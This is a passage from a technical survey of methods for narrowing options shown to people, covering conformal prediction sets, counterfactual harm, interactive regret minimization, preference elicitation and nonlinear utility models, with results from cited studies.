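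The argument for a stated probability is strongest where one option is right and leaving it out does serious harm. A doctor can judge the diagnoses on a list, but she can't tell how often the program drops the true one unless somebody has measured it. If missing the true diagnosis in one case in 20 is too often for a serious disease, the hospital can require one in 100 and accept longer lists. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) mentions a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions, and cites a study in which doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

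### How conformal prediction builds a set

*Conformal prediction* turns a program's scores into a *prediction set*, a list that contains the right option with a probability chosen beforehand. Suppose a classifier (a program that gives each possible label a probability) sorts photographs into 16 categories, and its designer wants the set to contain the right category 90% of the time.

1. She collects a *calibration set* of photographs that the classifier did not train on and whose categories she knows. Say there are 99.
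2. She scores each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its right category. A high score means that the classifier thought the truth unlikely.
3. She sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* photographs and a permitted error rate of α, she takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.8.
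4. For a new photograph, the program lists every category with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

If the classifier gives "cat" 95%, the set contains only "cat". If it gives "cat" 45%, "dog" 30% and "bear" 21%, the set contains all three. If no category reaches 20%, the set is empty, and the program can show everything instead.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right category is on the list. This guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, but a bad classifier produces longer lists.

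The probability that the set contains the right option, called its *coverage probability*, is an average over both the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn and the cases that the program might be given. With 99 calibration photographs, the true rate for the threshold she ends up with is typically within about three points of 90%, and with 999 it is within about one. A program that keeps the right answer in 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones still reaches 90% if the unusual ones are a tenth of the total, but a patient with an unusual condition has only a 45% chance that the set contains the right answer.

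The symmetry fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example when a hospital starts to see different patients. Coverage also doesn't make a list useful. A program that showed all the options in 90% of cases and none in the rest would have 90% coverage. Above all, step 2 requires a right answer for every calibration case.

### Choosing strictly from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested how people use such sets. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories such as chair, truck or bear. Visual noise made the photographs hard to recognise. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

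In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and name a category outside it. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive error rate, and at its best settings people were more accurate than either people or the classifier alone. The paper reports accuracy with sets as a curve across error rates.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the same photographs, but with simulated people whose mistakes follow the pattern of real ones. The simulated person was right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% with the best conformal sets, while the same classifier scored 85.7% on the test photographs. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez found a gap between simulated and real accuracy, though both followed the same trend.

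Taking away the "Other" button improves accuracy, even though a strict set that lacks the right answer guarantees a mistake. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this with two counts from the lenient version. People rarely found the right answer when the set lacked it, and they more often chose wrongly when the set contained it. However, the second count includes people who picked a wrong category from inside the set, which the strict version would also have allowed. The difference in accuracy is solid, but the two counts explain only part of it.

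The test also favoured the strict version, because the classifier was better than the people at this task. If a program is worse at the task than the person using it, restricting her to its list could easily make her choices worse.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for the error rate at which people were most accurate, rather than fixing it in advance. With 120 calibration photographs there are only 120 different thresholds to try. They made the search faster by assuming that someone who picks the right category from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Each answer therefore shows how that person would have done under many other thresholds. On all but the easiest photographs, people were indeed more accurate on average with smaller sets that contained the answer.

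Searching for the list that makes people most accurate weakens the original promise, because that list may often leave out the right answer. De Toni and colleagues give an extreme example with three labels, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. People never confuse the second label with the third but often mistake either for the first. They are right 49% of the time if the program shows all three labels, and 60% of the time if it removes the first, since they always tell the other two apart. However, removing the first label means they are always wrong when it is the correct answer.

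No conformal set can match this, because conformal prediction always includes more likely labels before less likely ones. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the most accurate set is NP-hard. Their greedy algorithm accounts for which labels people confuse, and it raised the simulated person's accuracy on the photographs from 91.9% to 92.5%. The gain was larger on the noisiest photographs, from 86.0% to 87.4%.

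### Variable sets against a fixed top three

A designer could skip the calibration and always show the three most likely options. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether conformal sets are better than that. They registered their analysis in advance and randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help: none, the model's top three labels or a conformal set. They calibrated the conformal sets to contain the right answer as often as the top three did, and told people how often that was. People could still choose an answer outside the list.

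The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in an online comment, and say what type of thing a name in a sentence refers to. In the table, the effect size is the difference in average accuracy between people given conformal sets and people given the top three, divided by the typical spread between individuals.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Top three contain the answer | Conformal set contains the answer | Average length of conformal set | Effect size |
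|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 labels) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions (10 labels) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names (10 labels) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three on all three tasks, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

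The gain over other kinds of help was largest when the set held a single label. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the program giving one answer when it is confident, which a fixed list of three never does. A confident program can also mislead people. On the object task, people tended to do worse with help than without it on labels the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries. On the other two tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

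Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage that holds on average may not hold for subgroups, such as the cases that receive long sets. People also found those cases harder, so they are most likely to rely on the list there.

### Counting the people whom a list misleads

A prediction set that omits the right answer does no harm if the person would have got the case wrong anyway. Straitouri and colleagues therefore define *counterfactual harm* to include only cases the person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the set. For tasks with a right answer, this is very close to counting omitted favourites, since the person would have chosen the right option from the full list but the program removed it.

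Suppose 100 people each judge one case, and 76 would be right alone. The set drops the right answer in five cases, three of them among the 76. Of the other 24 people, 22 still have the right answer in their set, and the smaller set helps 15 of them find it. Accuracy rises from 76% to 88%, but harm is 3%, because three people who would have been right alone are now wrong. The 12-point gain is the 15 people helped minus the three harmed, so accuracy alone doesn't show the harm.

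Harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person judging the same case both with and without a list. But if a person who is right with a long list would also be right with any shorter list containing the answer, then a list causes harm exactly when she would be right without it and it lacks the answer. A designer can count these cases from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

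She can also limit harm in advance, with an extension of conformal prediction called *conformal risk control*. She widens the sets until

(number of harmed calibration cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, at most nine of them may be harmed, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. The 1 added to the nine allows for the possibility that the next case is harmed.

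The method depends on an assumption that no experiment can check. A weaker version, which experiments can check, requires only that people are right at least as often, on average, with shorter lists that contain the answer as with longer ones. Under this version, the method gives a range for the harm instead of a single number. The lower end is the simple count, and the upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the list contained the answer. In the example with 100 people, harm could be between 3% and 25%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide on real data too.

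The experiments used the noisy photographs, with people's real answers and five classifiers. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm. The most accurate setting always exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a designer who wanted to stay within that limit had to give up some accuracy. The method treats all mistakes as equally bad, though missing a cancer is worse than mistaking a knife for a clock.

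### Narrowing a series of actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends strict narrowing to tasks in which each choice changes what can be done next. In its experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the other fires could spread. An AI agent trained on the game scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only among those whose scores were close enough to the best.

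One setting controlled how close a score had to be. At one extreme the player had to follow the agent, and at the other she could choose any burning tile. At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the agent alone. A player's score is roughly the number of tiles lost, so players with help lost about 30% fewer tiles than those without it. The agent alone lost about 28% fewer, so most of the gain came from the agent, and the players' choices added a small improvement.

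This experiment has no coverage guarantee. Nobody knew the right tile at each step, so Straitouri and colleagues tuned the setting on the final score. The program may often have removed the best move, but they measured only how narrowing the options affected the score, not how often this happened. This approach is possible in a game with a score, but many decisions have no score at the end.

### When the model never wrote a right answer

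A language model's answers to an open question may not include the right one, unlike a classifier's 16 categories, which always do. When the right answer is missing, no selection rule can help. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate how much error this makes unavoidable. They have the model write a fixed number of answers to each calibration question, then count the questions for which no answer matches the reference. If that happens for 30 of 199 questions, the minimum achievable risk is 30/200, or 15%, so a 10% target can't be met.

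Above that minimum, the method works much as before. The program scores each answer's reliability and keeps the answers that score above a threshold set by calibration. Strictly, the threshold formula needs a limit slightly above the minimum, 15.5% in this example. Writing more answers per question can lower the minimum, because each extra answer is another chance to get one right.

The reliability score combines the model's confidence in an answer, the answer's similarity to the others, and the size of its cluster of equivalent answers relative to the largest cluster. Like the clustering rules that treat isolated outputs as noise, this score penalizes a right answer that the model wrote only once. If right answers are often rare among the outputs, calibration lowers the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes the lists longer.

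Azizi (2026) describes the same ceiling in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* and tries to predict which questions it affects. The method asks the model to restate or clarify the question in several ways, samples answers to each version, and clusters them. A question is *matchable* if one of the clusters matches the reference answer. A small classifier predicts this from the question alone, before the model has written anything.

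The guarantee then depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the permitted error is 10%, and 15% of the questions the classifier accepts as matchable turn out not to be, coverage for the accepted questions lies between 75% and 85%. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the lists contained the reference answer for an average of 74% of accepted questions and 65% of questions overall.

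Software that removes options from generated pools should therefore report separately how often the pool lacks a right answer and how often selection discards one that was there. Better or more varied generation reduces the first rate, and longer or better-chosen lists reduce the second. In the test of PoolDPP on ambiguous database queries, the pools lacked more than half of the valid readings, and selection discarded about half of the rest.

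### What replaces the right answer in matters of taste

Both methods for open questions count an answer as acceptable only if it means the same as a reference answer. Holiday plans and building designs have no such reference. The closest substitute is the plan a person picks after reading the whole pool, so losing the right answer would mean leaving that plan out of the options shown.

To calibrate the shortlist, a designer would ask 99 people to read full pools and would record each person's choice. A model would give every plan a probability of being chosen, and the designer would set the threshold as she did for photographs. The shortlist for the next person from the same population would then contain that person's favourite with a probability of 90%. Like the k-hit query that Zeighami and Wong criticise, this method chooses the list most likely to contain the favourite, but the list's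 length varies and the method is checked against real choices.

In the eight-plan example, with weights spread evenly and nothing known about the individual, a list of three can include the favourite of at most 75% of people. Guaranteeing 90% requires four plans, A, B, E and F, which include the favourite of 93%. This guarantee applies to the population as a whole, and the 7% who favour C never see it on the list.

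The calibration choices have to come from people who saw the full pool of plans. If they come from earlier shortlists, nobody can choose a plan that the program always removes, so the measured rate of omission can be zero however many people would have preferred that plan. A shortlist is meant to save people from reading full pools, but a random sample of people could do that reading for everyone else. Their choices may still be unreliable if the pools are so long that people stop reading carefully.

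A designer could also limit the size of the loss instead of its frequency. Conformal risk control works with any bounded loss that can only shrink as the list grows, and the regret ratio is such a loss. In the example, showing A, B and F omits the favourite of 25% of people, but they lose less than 1% of their utility on average, so a list of three would meet a 1% limit on average regret. This approach requires people to put numbers on how much they value each plan, which is harder than picking one.

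Strict narrowing is harder to defend for plans than for photographs. With photographs, it prevents people from mistakenly naming a wrong category outside the set. But someone who prefers a plan outside the shortlist may be choosing correctly, since her preference defines the right answer. A lenient version would let her choose that plan by keeping the removed plans one click away.

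## Asking the person questions before narrowing the set

The rules in the earlier sections choose one list for everybody. In the eight-plan example, such a list needs five plans to include the favourite of every person with a linear utility, because people disagree about how much savings matter. Supporters of the seventh position think the program should first ask each person about their preferences, since a few answers can make the list several plans shorter.

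*Strongly Truthful Interactive Regret Minimization* (Xie, Wong and Lall, 2019) compares a program that asks the user questions to an estate agent who doesn't yet know what a buyer wants. The agent shows her a few houses, asks which she likes best, uses her answer to rule out unsuitable houses, and picks a few more to show her. On a dataset with four attributes, a system that asked nothing had to return more than 1,000 items to identify the user's favourite, while one that asked questions needed to show as few as 25.

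The questions are also fairly easy to answer. *Finding Favourite Tuples on Data Streams with Provably Few Comparisons* (2023) relies on the observation that people are better at comparing items than at scoring them. Someone who can't say whether savings deserve a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 can often say whether she prefers plan B or plan C.

### How each answer narrows the choice

If a person has a linear utility with weights *v* and prefers plan *p* to plan *q*, then *v*·(*p* − *q*) is above zero. The weights that make the two plans tie form a boundary, and her answer shows which side of it her weights are on. The program can discard the weights on the other side, along with every plan that is best only for those weights.

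With two criteria, the possible weights on savings lie on a line from 0 to 1. In the example, the favourite changes at 1/4, 3/7, 1/2 and 4/5, which gives the order F, E, C, B, A. The program can find the favourite as follows:

1. It asks her to choose between B and C, which tie at a weight of 1/2.
2. If she picks B, her favourite is A or B, and comparing those two settles it.
3. If she picks C, her favourite is C, E or F, and the program asks about E and F. If she picks F, that is her favourite.
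4. If she picks E, the program asks her to compare C and E, and her choice is her favourite.

Nobody needs more than three comparisons. If weights are spread evenly, three quarters of people need only two.

Longer lists don't need many more questions, because comparing two plans in the middle of the order halves the candidates. Ten comparisons are enough to find the favourite among 1,000 candidates. Xie and colleagues call this method *Median* and extend it to questions that show more than two plans.

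With three criteria, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. Suppose plan *p* scores 1/2, 0 and 1/2 on the criteria, and plan *q* scores 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Anyone who prefers *p* gives the first criterion more weight than the second, so the program discards the half of the triangle where the second weighs more. Each plan that could be the favourite is best in some region of the triangle. The program deletes a plan once the answers have ruled out its whole region, even if the person has never seen that plan.

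The program can also stop before it is down to one plan. Xie and colleagues scale the scores so that the best on each criterion is 1, and measure the distance between two sets of weights by adding up their absolute differences on all *d* criteria. If no two sets of weights in the remaining region are more than ε/(2*d*) apart, the program can pick any set in the region and recommend the plan that scores highest under it, and the person's regret ratio will be at most ε.

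All of this assumes a linear utility, so the program deletes plan D before asking anything, even if only D meets the person's minimum requirements.

### Invented items and real ones

*Interactive regret minimization* (Nanongkai, Lall and colleagues, 2012) introduced this approach. Its algorithm, *UtilityApprox*, shows the person invented items, so it can split the range of her possible weights at the most useful point. Suppose her weight on savings is between 0.5 and 1. Halving that range requires two plans that tie at a weight of 0.75, and no two of the eight plans do. The program can instead invent two that do, one with 2 for savings and 0 for speed and the other with 0 for savings and 6 for speed.

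Xie and colleagues object to showing invented items because a buyer may want a house that doesn't exist, and then feel cheated when she asks to visit it. UtilityApprox reduces this risk by making its invented items so poor that the best item she sees is always real. But this can produce absurd questions, such as one about a house of 0.1 square feet for $100.

Xie and colleagues call an algorithm *strongly truthful* if it shows only real items, and they propose two such algorithms that work with any number of criteria. *UH-Random* shows a few plans drawn at random from those that could still be the person's favourite. *UH-Simplex* chooses them by a rule that provably limits the number of questions. In typical settings, their methods needed half as many questions as UtilityApprox to reach the same regret ratio. They needed about a quarter as many to find the exact favourite.

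Another way to ask fewer questions is to learn more from each one. In *Sorting-based Interactive Regret Minimization*, Zheng and Chen (2020) ask the person to rank the items on the screen. Ranking four plans settles all six comparisons between them, while picking the best settles only three. Zheng and Chen report far fewer rounds than UtilityApprox or the 2019 algorithms, although each round takes more effort.

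The program can also search for one of a person's top *m* plans instead of her favourite. Liao and colleagues review two algorithms, HD-PI and RH, that can do this. In the example, everyone has B or E among her top two, so one question is enough to find a top-two plan, though often not her favourite.

### How many questions are needed

A person can find her favourite among *n* plans with *n* − 1 comparisons, by comparing the best plan so far with the next one. A program that chooses its questions well can ask far fewer. But if each question shows two plans, *t* answers can lead to at most 2^*t* conclusions, so when any of 200 plans might be the favourite, some people have to answer at least eight questions. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any number of criteria, some pools require a number of questions that grows at least as fast as log *n*. With two criteria, Median achieves this rate.

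If the program only has to limit the regret ratio to ε, the number of questions no longer depends on the size of the pool. For a fixed number of criteria, UtilityApprox needs a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), and no method can improve on that rate. The number of criteria, *d*, matters more. *Finding Favourite Tuples on Data Streams with Provably Few Comparisons* gives UtilityApprox's worst case as on the order of *d* log(*d*/ε) questions.

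*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning a person's full set of weights to within ε takes at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) comparisons. If utility functions can take any form in which a higher score never hurts, even finding the best outcome for two people together can require information that grows exponentially with the number of criteria. This is a strong practical reason to assume linear utilities, although it doesn't make the assumption true.

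They used their method to find out how people want donor hearts allocated. Participants answered an average of about 40 questions each, comparing possible results of an entire allocation system, such as survival after transplant and deaths on the waiting list. Judged by the combined weights from these answers, the current US policy achieves 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and a policy optimized for those weights achieves 95%.

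### Wrong answers

These methods treat every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer can delete the person's favourite without her knowing. *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback* (Chen and Wong, 2024) gives the example of a car buyer who accidentally clicks on the more expensive of two cars. The program then assumes she is willing to spend more, and it may delete the best car for her. In the paper's tests on a million items with four attributes, methods that ignored errors returned the best item less than 70% of the time.

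Chen and Wong distinguish two kinds of error. *Random errors* are slips such as a misplaced click. The program can ask the same question three times and take the majority answer, which reduces a 5% error rate to 0.7% if the slips are independent. *Persistent errors* come from a bias, so the person gives the same wrong answer each time. For example, a buyer may keep choosing a $10,000 car discounted to $5,000 over a slightly better car that costs $5,000. Repeating the question doesn't help and may annoy her.

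Their remedy is to keep a plan until it contradicts more answers than the person is likely to have got wrong. If the program allows for *i* mistakes, a plan survives as long as some set of weights ranks it first and contradicts at most *i* answers. This makes the final list longer, but only up to a limit:

1. Suppose *r* plans survive after the person has compared every pair. There are *r*(*r* − 1)/2 comparisons among them, and each has one loser.
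2. A plan that lost more than *i* of these comparisons would contradict more than *i* answers, so the program would have deleted it. There are therefore at most *i* × *r* losses in total.
3. It follows that *r* is at most 2*i* + 1.

A list of three plans can therefore allow for one wrong answer, and a list of five can allow for two. In the eight-plan example, four questions are enough to allow for one wrong answer. The program asks the person to compare A with B, B with C, C with E, and E with F. Someone who likes B best and answers correctly gets the list A, B and C.

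The table compares this with the other ways of narrowing the eight plans. It assumes that utilities are linear, that weights are spread evenly, and that each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the highest rate in the earlier studies that Chen and Wong cite.

| Method | Questions | Plans on the final list | Favourite omitted, no mistakes | Favourite omitted, 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
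| Best list of three | 0 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Best list of four | 0 | 4 | 7% | 7% |
| Ask about B and C, then show what remains | 1 | 2 or 3 | 0% | 5% |
| Ask until one plan remains | 2 or 3 | 1 | 0% | 11% |
| Ask four questions, allow for one mistake | 4 | 3 at most | 0% | 1.4% at most |

Asking questions until one plan remains leaves out the person's favourite more often than showing four plans without asking anything, because any wrong answer eliminates it. Asking one question and then showing a short list works better than either, because the question removes clearly unsuitable plans and the list leaves room for error.

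Chen and Wong report accuracy close to 100% in most of their experiments, often with fewer than 30 questions. Two older machine learning methods needed more than 60 on a large dataset. But Chen and Wong's method assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, and their own example of the discounted car is a reason to doubt this. A buyer who overrates discounts will make the same mistake in every comparison that involves one, so the number of mistakes can easily exceed what the program allows for.

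### Finding the few attributes that matter

The number of questions can become impractical when items have many attributes. In tests by Liao and colleagues, UtilityApprox needed 91 questions with 10 attributes, about 1,100 with 100, and 5,989 with 500. UH-Random, UH-Simplex and HD-PI failed on data with many attributes because they couldn't compute the geometry.

Their own system, *FHDR*, shares the assumption behind their AttributeSubset algorithm, that at most five attributes matter to any one person, but it asks questions to find them. Each question shows two real items, described by no more than seven attributes, and asks the person to treat them as identical in every other way. She picks one or says that none of these attributes matters to her. With 100 attributes, FHDR works in three phases:

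1. It divides the attributes into 15 blocks and asks one question about each. If she says that none of a block's attributes matters, it drops the whole block. If three attributes matter to her, at most 21 remain.
2. It searches the rest by *group testing*, a technique for finding a few defective items by testing batches. Suppose she picks an item when the question shows attributes 1 to 4, but says that 3 and 4 don't matter. Then 1 or 2 must matter, and a question about attribute 1 alone comes next. This phase takes 11 questions on average.
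3. It runs a version of UH-Random on the attributes that are left, reusing her earlier answers.

In the abstract of a paper first posted in December 2025, Liao and colleagues report that FHDR needs fewer than 30 rounds on real datasets under the default setting. However, it took 30 to 40 questions on a basketball-player dataset with 104 attributes, compared with 1,149 for UtilityApprox. On synthetic data with 100 attributes, FHDR took 29 questions when two attributes mattered and 42 when five did.

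Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The simulated users had to keep answering UtilityApprox's questions until the total uncertainty about their weights was below one billionth, far more precision than a choice between real items requires. FHDR also benefited from the assumption that few attributes mattered, which was true of all these users. Their answers contained no mistakes, and Liao and colleagues leave the handling of unreliable answers to future work.

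A survey of 30 participants, mostly university students, checked whether real people consider so few attributes. Each participant looked at cars described by 57 attributes, houses by 33 and basketball players by 104, then marked the attributes they had considered. For cars, 12 of the 30 marked exactly three. Across all three datasets, more than 80% marked at most five. FHDR could fail for those who marked more, because it stops looking for attributes once it has found five. People filling in such a survey may also overlook attributes that influenced them.

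### How people responded to the questions

The same 30 people then used FHDR and UH-Random to choose a car. With UH-Random, they had to select two to seven attributes at the start. They rated FHDR's way of asking 7.10 on average and UH-Random's 6.37. Eighteen preferred FHDR's recommendations, eight preferred UH-Random's and four thought them comparable. Both methods took about a minute and a half on average. Nobody checked whether a recommended car was the one the person would have picked from all 5,500.

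FHDR let participants stop whenever they liked, and 20 of the 30 stopped after 16 questions or fewer. Five of these 20 answered no questions, so FHDR gave them a list made without any information about them, and none of the five preferred it to UH-Random's recommendation. Of the 25 who answered at least one question, 18 preferred FHDR's list. On average, participants skipped about half of the questions they were shown.

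A system that needs 30 answers may get only 10 or 15 from someone buying a car, although participants in the heart transplant study answered about 40 questions. The system should therefore have a reasonable list ready at every point where a person might stop, as FHDR does.

People may also struggle to answer a question honestly. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people whose priorities conflict. In their example, someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family. If the choice is between a thousand strangers and her mother, she may have no settled answer. A program that forces her to choose may get an arbitrary answer and treat it as showing how she weighs her priorities.

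They suggest letting people say that they can't decide, and in their simulations this considerably reduced the number of questions needed. The eight-plan example shows one reason. If someone says that B and C are equally good, her weight on savings must be close to 1/2, whereas picking B shows only that it is above 1/2. But if she can't decide because she is torn between two things she cares about deeply, rather than indifferent, the program should keep both plans and let her take her time.

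### When the questions shape the preference

A more basic objection is that the person may not have a preference until she starts choosing. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) describe a new hiker who asks an AI agent to recommend boots. She can state her size and budget, but she can't say what lug depth she wants if she has never heard of it, even though it affects what terrain she can safely walk on. They argue that agents should help people construct their preferences as well as ask about them.

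One paper borrows a classification of product features from economics. People can state what they want from a *search* feature, such as price, when asked. They need examples to judge an *experience* feature and an explanation to judge a *credence* feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

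*CoShop*, a benchmark built in June 2026, tests whether AI agents can give this kind of help. An agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, and in that time it can ask at most 20 questions and show at most ten items. These limits are based on earlier estimates of how many questions people tolerate before they give up. The agent then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed so far. The agent succeeds if she picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

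None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time on any of the three catalogues, which covered clothes, films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target, the shopper's favourite item, 94.3% of the time when it received all her preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 had the best result, on clothes. It listed the target 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time because she sometimes failed to recognise it.

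The models asked questions and showed examples, but they almost never explained technical features. They also tended to describe items by features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

These percentages depend on a language model playing the shopper, and newer agents may do better. The test also counts only one item as right, although a real shopper might be just as happy with another. But the simulated shoppers were in some ways easier to help than real people, because they formed each preference after a single message and never forgot or revised it.

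If preferences develop during the conversation, a program can delete a plan the person would later prefer, even when every answer is honest. The new hiker would tell FHDR that lug depth doesn't matter, and FHDR would drop the attribute for good. Liao and colleagues accept that people often form preferences as they decide, and argue from this against asking people to select attributes at the start. It is also a reason not to drop an attribute permanently because of an early answer. A safer program would explain an unfamiliar attribute before asking about it. It would use early answers only to decide what to show next, and keep the plans those answers count against in case she changes her mind.

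## Do the recorded scores capture what the person wants?

Most of the seven positions work from the recorded scores, and many also assume that a person values a plan by a weighted sum of those scores. A shortlist built this way can fail a person who combines the scores differently or cares about something that nobody recorded.

### A person with a minimum requirement

Suppose a person needs a speed of at least 7 and wants the highest savings among the plans that reach it. In the eight-plan example, D, E, F and H are fast enough, and she prefers D because it saves the most. No weighted sum ranks D first, so a rule that assumes linear utilities may leave it out.

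The shortlist A, C and F has the smallest worst-case loss of any three-plan list under linear utilities, but it is a poor list for her because only F is fast enough, and F gives her savings of 1 instead of 5.

Asking her to compare plans works better, but the program still recommends the wrong one. It starts with B and C, which are both too slow for her. Suppose she picks C because it is closer to what she needs. She then prefers E to F and E to C, so the program recommends E, which saves a point less than D. A person with a linear utility and a weight on savings between 1/4 and 3/7 would give the same answers, so the program cannot detect from her answers that its assumption is wrong. Since neither B nor C is any use to her, she might instead pick B in the first comparison for its higher savings, and the program would then delete every plan she could accept.

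Bergup and colleagues report some evidence that people reject weighted sums. In the university energy project, they showed stakeholders hypothetical designs and asked whether strength on one objective made up for weakness on another. The stakeholders largely rejected the compensation that a weighted sum implies. Most also valued an improvement more when a design was doing badly on that objective than when it was doing well. The evidence comes from eleven people judging one campus, and the method for measuring how much compensation they accepted was rough.

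A program can handle simple minimum requirements by asking about them before comparing plans. If this person says she needs a speed of at least 7, four plans remain, and asking what she wants next leads straight to D. However, people sometimes state a minimum they would waive for a good enough offer, so it is safer to keep the plans that narrowly miss it.

### Regret-minimizing sets for curved utilities

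Nanongkai and colleagues defined regret-minimizing sets for any class of utility functions, but their algorithms and guarantees cover only linear ones. *k-Regret Queries with Nonlinear Utilities* (Kessler Faulkner, Brackenbury and Lall, 2015) extends the approach to several families of nonlinear functions, with three algorithms that build on one called Cube.

In the *convex* and *concave* families, a plan's value is still a sum with one term for each criterion, but each term is a curved function of the plan's score on that criterion. Each extra point is worth more than the last in the convex family, which favours plans that score very high on a few criteria, and less than the last in the concave family, which favours balanced plans.

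D is never the favourite of anyone with a convex utility. It lies below the straight line between C and E, so some point on that line beats it on both scores. A convex utility is never higher at a point between C and E than at the better of the two, so C or E is worth at least as much as D. A, B, C, E and F therefore include a favourite for everyone with a convex utility, as they do for everyone with a linear one.

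A concave utility can put D first. Suppose each point of speed up to 7 is worth 10, speed beyond 7 is worth nothing, and each point of savings is worth 1. D is then worth 75, E 74 and F 71, which is how the person who needs a speed of 7 ranks them. Her regret ratio from the list A, C and F is only 5%, although she gets a fifth of the savings she could have had. If each point of speed up to 7 were worth 100, these three plans would keep the same order but the ratio would fall to 0.6%. The regret ratio is therefore not very informative about people with minimum requirements, because it depends on how much value the modeller assigns to meeting them.

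Guarantees are weaker when utilities are curved. Cube's proof relies on a weighted sum, where losing a tenth of the scale on one criterion lowers utility by a tenth of what that criterion can contribute. On a steep part of a curve, the same drop can lower it much more. A weak guarantee still holds for any sum with one term per criterion, provided that no term is negative and a higher score never lowers a term. If the list includes the best plan on each of *d* criteria, a person loses at most 1 − 1/*d* of her favourite plan's value, which is 50% with two criteria and 80% with five. Her favourite is worth at most the sum of the most she could get from each criterion, and that sum is at most *d* times its largest term. The plan that is best on that criterion gives her at least the largest term.

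#### Multiplying the scores

A *multiplicative* utility raises each score to a power between 0 and 1, which acts as that score's weight, and multiplies the results. A plan that scores close to zero on any criterion that matters therefore has a very low utility, even if it scores well on the others.

*K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* defends the multiplicative form by citing an observation from economics that the more of something a person has, the less an extra unit makes up for a shortage of something else. For example, adding 4 GB of memory makes a major difference to an old home computer with half a gigabyte, but would probably go unnoticed on a server with 256 GB.

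The paper's main example is weaker. An online shop records each computer's processor speed, from 1.7 to 3.0, and its brand recognition, from 50 to 90. Adding the scores with equal weights picks the computer with the best-known brand and the slowest processor, but multiplying them with equal powers picks one that is good on both. The results differ largely because the brand scores are about thirty times as large as the speed scores. If each score is first divided by the highest value on its criterion, adding with equal weights also picks the balanced computer.

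The paper's algorithm, *MinVar*, divides the pool into boxes as Cube does, but places the boundaries so that the boxes hold similar numbers of plans. Its guaranteed limit on the worst loss shrinks as ln(1 + 1/*k*^(1/(*d*−1))). For long lists, this is nearly the same as Cube's rate with linear utilities, 1/*k*^(1/(*d*−1)). In the example, MinVar also returns A, C and F. That list has a worst loss of 17% under multiplicative utilities, compared with 6.3% under linear ones. The smallest worst loss for any list of three under multiplicative utilities is 10%, which A, B and E achieve.

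*Constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) functions connect the linear and multiplicative forms:

utility = (sum over criteria of weight × score^*b*)^(1/*b*)

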